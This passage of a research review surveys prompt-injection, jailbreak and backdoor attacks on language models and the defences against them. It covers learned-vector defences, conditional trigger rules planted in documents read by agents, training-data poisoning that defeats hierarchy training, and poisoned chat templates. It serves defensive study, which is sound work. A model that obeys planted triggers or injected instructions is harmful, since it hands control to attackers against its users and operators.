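The vectors stopped more attacks than the written markers did, but they also made the model skip many legitimate questions from the user. The model seems to have learned, in part, to drop any extra question, wherever it appeared. In backdoor terms, the behaviour often appeared without its trigger. Chen and colleagues had measured overall answer quality, which can stay high when a model ignores a second request.

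Both defences also made answers to everyday requests worse. Penman had Claude Haiku 5.5 compare answers to 805 requests with and without each defence. A score of 50% would mean no difference, and DefensiveTokens scored 39.6% and Meta-SecAlign 31.6%. Penman was promoting a competing method. The separation test for DefensiveTokens used only 300 questions, but the 36-point loss on trusted questions is too large to be chance.

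Semantic Overlays uses program code to mark which parts of the input are untrusted. Small trained networks then adjust the frozen model's activations at the marked positions. Penman also tried a simpler version that adds one fixed, learned vector per layer at those positions. On Qwen3.5-9B, this version achieved a separation of 98.4%, and the model answered 92.9% of trusted questions, about the same as without a defence. Learned vectors can therefore protect a model with little effect on the share of trusted questions it answers when code determines where the untrusted text begins and ends. DefensiveTokens instead rely on the model to identify the untrusted text from markers in its input.

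Tests with fixed attacks probably overstate the security of all these defences. An attacker with access to the weights defeated the main version of Semantic Overlays in 72% of 50 cases, but further training on such attacks reduced this to 14%. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes an attack refined through reinforcement learning that succeeded 97% of the time against the open model GPT-OSS-20B, and 85% of the time when the model had SecAlign training.

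The defence in *Heads of Security* cut this to 10%. It trains gates that let each attention head shift its attention between trusted and untrusted tokens, which a soft prompt cannot do within a single layer. Defences that train the model's weights have also improved. *SecOPD* (2026) gives the model feedback on each token instead of on whole answers, and reports an attack success rate about ten times lower than the previous best under the strongest adaptive attack.

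### Instructions hidden among opinions

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reused DefensiveTokens for a harder task. A model read several people's opinions on a policy question, such as whether to lower the voting age, and wrote a statement of their consensus. An attacker replaced one opinion with text meant to change the result. Gudiño-Rosero measured how often this changed the statement's position among agreement, disagreement and ambiguity.

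Without a defence, attacks changed the position of Llama 3.1 8B's statement in 57.9% of cases. Gudiño-Rosero first trained the model's weights to prefer the unaffected statements, then froze the weights and trained 20 vectors. Together, these steps lowered the rate only to 46–47%, about the same as SecAlign++ on the same retrained model. The thesis does not separate the vectors' effect from that of the earlier training, so the vectors may have contributed very little.

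The task may explain much of the difference from the earlier results. Some of the attacks used invented statistics or appeals to authority, which resemble arguments a real participant might make. The model also had to use the content of the opinions, so it could not ignore the data. The vectors may also have been less effective because Gudiño-Rosero trained them on one version of the model and used them on a compressed one.

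A different approach reduced the rate to 20.2%. One model removed suspected attacks, another summarised each opinion and its position, and reinforcement learning taught Llama to count the positions before writing. The first two steps brought the rate down to 41.6%, and the training accounted for the rest of the drop. Much of the original problem therefore seems to have been that the model could not reliably work out the majority, which no general rule about untrusted text would fix.

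### Adding vectors to a written defence

A defender can combine written instructions with learned vectors. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SOS, did this in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* to stop users from extracting an application's hidden system prompt. They tested 1,200 public applications on six platforms and got 1,064 to reveal their prompts. About 52% of the prompts they obtained contained written instructions not to reveal them. Such instructions therefore often fail, but measuring how much they help would require knowing how many of the applications that didn't reveal their prompts also had them.

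The researchers then examined attention inside models and found that, as a model began its answer, its attention shifted from the defensive instruction towards the attacker's request. They call this attention drift. Their defence, AREA, keeps the written instruction and places a trained soft prompt after it to draw attention back. AREA protected prompts about as well as the best earlier methods, including two that replaced the whole system prompt with learned vectors, and left the applications over 33% more usable on average.

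This design states the rule in words and uses learned vectors to make the model more likely to apply it. That would help when the model can interpret a rule but the rule's influence fades, which may also be why some written trigger rules fail in long prompts. However, this task differs from resisting injected instructions because here the user is the attacker.

### Vectors computed from a knowledge graph

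The protective vectors described so far were trained against attacks. In *BadSKP*, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in vectors with another purpose. They studied systems that answer questions using a knowledge graph, a network of facts whose nodes are entities, such as universities, and whose links are the relations between them.

Some of these systems convert the relevant part of the graph to text and put it in the prompt. Others do this but also pass that part of the graph through a graph neural network, which summarises it as a vector. The language model then receives

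[g; E(T, q)]

where g is the vector, T is the graph as text and q is the question. The vector is a soft prompt, but the network computes a new one for each question.

Lyu and colleagues planted an instruction in the text attached to one university to make the model refuse to answer. They then tested five systems built on Llama 2 7B with ten questions about that university. The three systems that received only text refused, while the two that also received a vector answered correctly.

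Ten questions about one university are a small test, and the five systems differ in more than the vector, so the researchers varied the vector within a single system, G-Retriever. With the planted instruction in the text, the model refused when it had no vector, a random vector or a vector of zeros. It answered correctly with a vector computed from the graph, even when that graph contained the planted instruction. The resistance therefore depends on the vector's content, not just on having an extra input.

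They call their explanation semantic anchoring. The vector summarises facts about the entity in the question, so it should keep the model's internal state close to the question's original meaning and away from the planted command. They measured this with

Δ(h) = S_Q(h) − S_C(h)

where h is the activation from which the model predicts its next token. S_Q is the average similarity between h and the question tokens most like it, and S_C is the same for the command tokens. With the graph's vector, h became more similar to the question.

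This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model that is about to answer a question may have an internal state closer to that question regardless of what stopped it from refusing. A simpler explanation is that the vectors may push the model towards giving an answer, since G-Retriever's graph network had learned to produce vectors that help it answer questions. In the published example, G-Retriever could not answer even with clean text unless it had the graph's vector. Testing a vector computed from an unrelated part of the graph would help distinguish the two explanations. If that vector also prevented refusals, the protection would not come from the facts about the entity.

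Larger tests used 300 questions for each of four entities, but only on the two systems with vectors. Attacks that changed only the text caused refusals at most 13% of the time. When the goal was an irrelevant answer, they succeeded 33% to 88% of the time. Some of those successes may have been ordinary mistakes, since the systems got 27% to 45% of questions wrong without any attack. Even so, the results give little evidence of protection against anything except refusals.

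The protection also depended on the graph network. With four networks in G-Retriever, the simpler text attack caused refusals 0%, 22%, 44% and 62% of the time. These results suggest that the protection varies greatly between designs, although Lyu and colleagues describe it as a general property of systems with soft prompts.

### When the source of the vectors is corrupted

The vector offers no protection if an attacker can control what it encodes. Lyu and colleagues altered the graph so that the network produced a vector favouring the attacker's goal, without changing the network or the language model. When both the vector and the text were corrupted, the attack caused refusals 70% to 100% of the time and irrelevant answers 80% to 100% of the time. The attack was a backdoor because the behaviour appeared only for questions about the chosen entity, and accuracy on other questions fell by at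 most five points.

This is a worst case, because the attacker knew the details of the whole system. Filtering unnatural text out of the graph helped little and removed so much legitimate text that accuracy fell sharply. Lyu and colleagues suggest instead monitoring the similarity between the model's internal state and the question, and treating unusually low similarity as a warning.

In a second scenario, the attacker also supplied the network that produces the vectors. The attack then caused refusals 87% to 100% of the time, even after the victim had trained the network further on clean data.

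DefensiveTokens avoid the first problem because they are fixed, and an attacker who controls only the data cannot alter them. But a user who downloads them must trust whoever trained them, as with any soft prompt. Like an instruction hierarchy, they are unlikely to stop a backdoor written into the system prompt.

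## Instruction-following ability and which model families are most exposed

Better instruction-following can make a model more or less exposed, depending on where the attacker's text is. A model that follows instructions well carries out a planted rule more faithfully, but it may also stick more closely to its operator's instructions and ignore orders that arrive in other material.

### Two effects of one ability

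An attack written in words succeeds only if the model treats the text as an instruction and then carries it out:

Pr(success) = Pr(accepts) × Pr(carries out | accepts)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak model accepts 80% of the instructions it finds in web pages and carries out half of those, while a strong model accepts 10% and carries out 95% of those. An instruction in a web page then succeeds 40% of the time on the weak model and 9.5% on the strong one. If the attacker puts the same instruction in the system prompt, both models accept it as the operator's, and the success rates rise to 50% and 95%.

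Zhang and colleagues put the rule among the assistant's own instructions, so their experiments mainly measured how well a model carries out a rule it has accepted. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku usually followed the rules more often than the three open models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more powerful models may be more susceptible because they follow instructions better. This is plausible, but they did not measure instruction-following ability separately, and the models also differ in size and training.

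Small changes can also reverse which of two models follows a rule more often. On Amazon reviews, Mistral followed the word rule 91.6% of the time and LLaMA2 72.4%. When the researchers repeated the trigger word, LLaMA2's rate rose to as much as 86.7%, while Mistral's fell to as little as 47.8%.

### Injected questions in 2023

In *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) put the attacker's text in the data instead. Eight models answered questions using search results, to which the researchers had added a second, harmless question. The system prompt told the models to ignore any instructions in the results, and tags marked where the results began and ended.

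The researchers used two measures. Let A be a model's accuracy on the user's questions without the injection, B its accuracy on them with the injection, and C its accuracy on the injected questions. Then

performance drop = (A − B) / A

discrimination = B / (B + C)

If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 40% and it answers 60% of the injected questions correctly, its performance drop is 0.5 and its discrimination is 0.4. A resistant model has a low drop and high discrimination.

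GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 resisted best. Among the open models, neither size nor general ability reliably predicted resistance. Llama 2 70B had the highest score of any model on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow users' general instructions, but it resisted no better than some smaller models. Vicuna 33B scored lower than Llama 2 70B but resisted better than most of the open models. Zephyr 7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral, scored 90.6% and resisted worst of all.

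These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because a model can be good at carrying out instructions and bad at recognising whose instructions they are. AlpacaEval is also a rough measure here, since it does not test whether a model obeys a standing instruction to ignore part of its input. Even the more resistant models could comply when the injected text told them to disregard the earlier prompt.

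### Does the operator's instruction win?

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, so that the operator's instructions prevail when they conflict with the user's. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, tested this with incompatible demands, such as a system prompt and a user asking for answers in different languages (English and French). Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 7B followed the system prompt only 4.3% to 17.8% of the time. Adding a sentence to the system prompt to insist on its demand raised this to at most 31.7%.

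Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3.1 70B followed the system prompt more often than the 8B model under one way of framing the request and less often under another. On IHEval, a broader test that also covers conversation history and tool outputs, the overall score did rise with size within the Qwen2.5 family, from 19.8 at 7 billion parameters to 29.1 at 14 billion and 42.8 at 32 billion.

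Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, compared eight models on 41 pairs of conflicting demands. Some models gave a demand more weight when it appeared in the system prompt, some gave it less, and some treated it almost the same wherever it appeared. Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest bias against the system prompt and followed it in only 10% of conflicts.

That model's internal activations contained the relevant information. A simple classifier could use them to predict which side would win with 97% balanced accuracy, 17 points better than a classifier that used only the details of the test case. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) likewise found signals of a conflict in early layers. These signals were stronger for conflicts between system and user than for conflicts between social cues, such as the views of a majority and a minority, but the models consistently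 resolved only the social conflicts. The models seem to have trouble acting on the conflict, much as some models detect a trigger and then fail to give the required answer.

Zeng and colleagues' method, V-Steer, changes how much each source contributes to the answer. In an attention head, the contribution of the token at position t to the score of a possible next word y is

cₜ = r · W(αₜvₜ)

where αₜ is the token's share of the attention, vₜ is its value vector, W is the head's output matrix and r is the vector the model uses to score y. Adding up cₜ over the system's demand and over the user's demand gives two totals. In heads where the user's total is larger by more than a set margin, V-Steer multiplies the system's value vectors by 3.5 and the user's by 0.25.

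If a head's totals were 0.3 for the system and 0.7 for the user, they would become 1.05 and 0.175. A soft prompt cannot make this change within a single layer.

V-Steer raised the share of conflicts in which the models followed the system prompt to between 70.2% and 92.0%, and barely slowed them down. On IHEval, V-Steer combined with a written reminder matched or beat a leading trained defence on three of four models. Training still worked better in some cases, such as the safety tests, where the best trained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.5%, compared with 39.1% for V-Steer alone and 75.4% for its best variant.

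A simpler version of the method, which treats the whole user message as the weaker source, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge test from 66.1% to 57.6%. A gentler setting lowered the score by only 1.9 points and still raised obedience to the system prompt from 6.8% to 60.6%. An earlier attempt in *Who is In Charge?* was less selective. Adding a fixed vector to the activations strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed more likely to follow, and even random vectors had some effect.

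V-Steer would probably strengthen a backdoor in the system prompt, since it amplifies system instructions whoever wrote them, though Zeng and colleagues did not test this. But models that give system instructions little priority over the user's are not protected either. Llama 3.1 8B follows the user's instruction in most direct conflicts, yet Fogel and colleagues found that it nearly always obeyed a planted system instruction to answer questions wrongly. A user who only asks a question does not openly contradict the planted instruction, so the model may not detect a conflict.

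### Trigger rules hidden in data

An attacker can also place a trigger rule in an email or document that an AI agent will read. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) compared such rules with plain orders in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*. They wrote 896 pairs of injected texts. Both texts in a pair had the same harmful goal, such as sending money to the attacker, but one ordered the action outright and the other made it depend on something the user would say later.

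Each test had two turns. The agent first did a harmless task that involved reading the document, and then the user sent a message containing the trigger. An attack succeeded only if the agent called the tool for the attacker's goal and the call ran in a simulated environment. The last column covers triggers that are polite remarks ending the conversation.

| Model | Plain order | Trigger rule | Trigger rule, closing remark |
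|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Agents given the plain order received the same second message and never acted on the order at that point, so the extra turn does not explain the difference. Closing remarks may work best as triggers because a user signing off gives the agent nothing else to do. When the trigger was a request for some other action, the rule succeeded at most 20.6% of the time.

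The two Llama models show both effects of instruction-following ability. The 70B model almost never obeyed a plain order, while the 8B model did so 13.4% of the time. But the 70B model was better at following the attacker's rule as written, waiting for the trigger and then acting in 26.1% of cases, compared with 8.4% for the 8B model. In most of the other cases where the 8B model acted, it did so too early, when it first read the document.

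Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that the added danger is greatest for capable models that reliably refuse plain orders. The Qwen models are an exception, since they refused every plain order and nearly every trigger rule, often remarking that the text looked like an attempt at fraud. So whether a model refuses plain orders does not predict how it will treat conditional ones. Comparisons between models are approximate because the researchers ran the open models in compressed form and the closed ones through their makers' services.

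The researchers then tested nine products, with 30 attempts each. Trigger rules made OpenAI's Codex leak planted data in 43% of attempts, Claude Code in 50% and Google's Gemini CLI in 83%. Plain orders succeeded in at most 3% of attempts on any product. These estimates are rough, with a 95% confidence interval for Codex of 27% to 61%. Many of the products also ran on their makers' smaller models (Claude Code used Claude Haiku 4.5), so the ranking is weak evidence about the companies' best models.

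Training a model to ignore instructions in data helps less against trigger rules than against plain orders. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way, followed none of the plain orders but still carried out 11.8% of the trigger rules. The undefended model carried out 34.3% in a related test. All the successful attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B took effect when the trigger arrived. By then the rule was part of the earlier conversation, and the training had covered only instructions in newly supplied data.

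A filter that checks documents before the model reads them may do better. Szczepaniak and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise conditional instructions. It cut the success rate from 34.3% to 3.0% while wrongly flagging about 5% of harmless documents. They caution that they did not harden it against attackers who adapt their wording.

### A backdoor in the weights defeats hierarchy training

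Hierarchy training fails more completely if an attacker has already tampered with the model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that developed DefensiveTokens, tested this on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*. They altered 2% of the instruction-tuning examples so that the model learned to obey any instruction enclosed by a trigger and ignore the original request. They then applied StruQ or SecAlign, as a developer unaware of the tampering might.

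In one task, the injected instruction was to output a phishing link. Ordinary injections succeeded at most 0.4% of the time with SecAlign and 39.4% with StruQ. Adding the trigger raised the rates to between 97.8% and 98.2% with SecAlign and between 96.4% and 100% with StruQ. The defences had trained the models to ignore ordinary injected instructions, but the training examples never contained the trigger, so the training did not counter the backdoor.

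The backdoor's effectiveness varied with the task and the number of altered training examples. When the injected instruction asked for an advertisement, SecAlign cut the backdoor's success rate on Mistral to 50%. In a third task, the attacker asked for a password that the system prompt told the model to keep secret. The backdoor succeeded 59.1% to 63.5% of the time against SecAlign, but it added little on Mistral, where ordinary injections succeeded more than half the time. On Qwen2, altering 0.5% of the training data worked about as well as altering 2%. With 0.1% altered, the attack succeeded only about 70% of the time, and StruQ reduced that to about 7%.

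This attack suggests that training a behaviour directly can erase differences between model families, though it changes the weights and so is not evidence about soft prompts themselves. Without a defence, the simplest ordinary injection produced the phishing link 96.2% of the time on Qwen2, 25.8% on Llama 3 and 5.8% on Mistral, while the backdoor produced it every time on all three.

### Planted instructions in seven families

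Fogel and colleagues' chat template experiments offer the widest comparison of how often open model families comply with a planted instruction. The table gives average accuracy on factual questions before the attack and during it, when the template contained an instruction to answer wrongly.

| Family | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 75.8% | 4.4% | 94% |
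| Aya Expanse | 95.2% | 6.6% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 | 92.7% | 7.1% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 89.4% | 9.2% | 90% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% | 81% |
| Phi | 88.6% | 19.5% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 and 3 | 91.4% | 25.3% | 72% |

Qwen again looks the least exposed, but its average depends heavily on the small Qwen3-4B, which often failed to comply. The families also differ in their mix of model sizes, and GPT-OSS and Aya Expanse have only one model each.

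Which model is more exposed depends on the task. In the AgentDojo tests, GPT-OSS-20B carried out the attacker's action 68.9% of the time, somewhat more often than Mistral-8B. On a second benchmark, where the planted instruction told agents to prefer a malicious tool, Mistral-8B chose that tool 83.0% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B chose it 33.5% of the time. Without the attack, GPT-OSS-20B already chose it 17.2% of the time.

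Defences against prompt injection did little, as expected for text in the system message. A written instruction to ignore injected orders lowered Mistral's attack success rate on the second benchmark from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task.

### Learned vectors and text on the same chat model

No published study appears to have compared a trained soft prompt with a plain written rule for the same trigger on the same chat model. Any ranking of the two methods by model family therefore has to be inferred from studies with different tasks. Two of the studies described earlier come close to a direct comparison. DefensiveTokens beat written reminders on the same four chat models, but the aim was to block an attack. Words that Hewitt and colleagues taught to Gemma did about as well as clear descriptions, but that study involved no hidden trigger.

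Yang and colleagues compared a learned vector with optimised text, using the same training objective for both. They wanted to make chat models answer 100 harmful requests that the models would normally refuse. They optimised the text with GCG, a method that uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace.

| Model | Optimised text | One learned vector |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 51% | 96% |
| Vicuna-13B | 48% | 95% |
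| Mistral (7B) | 30% | 82% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 21% | 60% |

The vector did better than the text on every model, by 39 to 52 points. This is fairly direct evidence that a vector can be stronger than text when both come from training, even for behaviour that safety training is meant to prevent. The text search probably underperformed, because limited memory forced the researchers to reduce its batch size. Neither attack encoded a condition, and the researchers did not test a plain written instruction.

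### Do vectors narrow the differences between families?

With harmful requests, the gap between the most and least exposed models was 30 points when the attacker used text and 36 when the attacker used vectors. Llama 2 resisted the attack about 1.6 times as often as Vicuna-7B with text, and ten times as often with a single vector. If written rules failed mainly because some models follow instructions poorly, and vectors did not depend on that ability, models should have differed less with vectors. Using several vectors instead of one raised the success rate on Llama 2 to 88%, so an attacker could make up much of the difference with a longer soft prompt.

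Optimised text may not depend on instruction-following either, so it is a poor stand-in for a written rule in this test. The image experiments are more relevant because they compared trained inputs with plain instructions. Excluding the three goals that the models met by default, the gap between the best and worst of the three models averaged 43 points for written instructions and 26 for images. The gap was smaller for images on seven of the nine goals. But two of the models share the Vicuna language model, so many of the differences did not come from the model family.

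DefensiveTokens also narrowed the differences between models. The gap between the most and least exposed of the four models was about 34 percentage points with a written reminder and 4 with the vectors. Some of this narrowing is automatic, because rates close to zero cannot differ much. The same is true near 100%, where most of the results for fixed sentences and pirate style lie.

Vectors seem to reduce the differences between models that come from instruction-following ability, but not those that come from safety training. Llama 2 repeated a fixed sentence or adopted a style as readily as Vicuna did, and resisted only when the vector had to overcome its training to refuse.

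### Susceptibility and access

The next table combines the most relevant results for each model family. The written-text results come from Zhang and colleagues (Mistral, GPT and Claude), Wang and colleagues (Llama), and Fogel and colleagues (Qwen and Gemma). The vector results come from Yang and colleagues (2024) and Chen's study of syllogisms (2026). Because the tasks differ, small gaps between rows are not meaningful.

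| Family | Written rule or instruction | Learned vector | Can a user load vectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B, 2026, word rule: 35.6% on Amazon reviews, at least 93.9% on four other datasets | Llama 2 7B, 2024, pirate style: 98–99% | Yes |
| Vicuna | No trigger rule tested | Vicuna-7B, 2024, pirate style: 97–98% | Yes |
| Mistral | Mistral-7B, 2024, word rule on DBPedia: 56.8–87.6% | Mistral-7B, 2024, pirate style: 84–93% | Yes, for open models |
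| Qwen | Qwen 2.5 and 3, 2026, order to answer wrongly: 72% of accuracy lost | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 2026, wrong answers in logic: 97.2–100% | Yes, for open models |
| Gemma | Gemma 2, 2026, order to answer wrongly: 92% of accuracy lost | Gemma 4 31B, 2026, wrong answers in logic: 92.9–94.4% | Yes |
| GPT | GPT-4 Turbo, 2024, word rule on DBPedia: 99.9–100% | Not tested directly | Not normally |
| Claude | Claude 3 Haiku, 2024, word rule on DBPedia: 98.4–99.9% | Not tested | Not normally |

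In 2024, the closed GPT and Claude models were at least as susceptible as the open models to written rules planted in the system prompt, and the best evidence since then does not suggest that stronger models ignore such rules. Every open family tested was highly susceptible to learned vectors on at least one task. The logic results do not involve a trigger, so they do not show how well a vector could implant triggered behaviour in Qwen or Gemma.

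The cells for GPT and Claude are empty because the models' weights were not accessible, and nothing in the results suggests that these models would be resistant to soft prompts. Access depends on how a company releases each model, so OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has open weights, could be tested like any Llama or Qwen model.

People who use open models are exposed to attacks through both learned soft prompts and written instructions, especially if they download copies from third parties. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million files on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, in a format that packages the weights with a chat template. The templates they altered passed all of the site's automated security scans. An attacker who can publish such a file can choose whichever method works best on that model, while an attacker who targets a closed service usually has to rely on written text.
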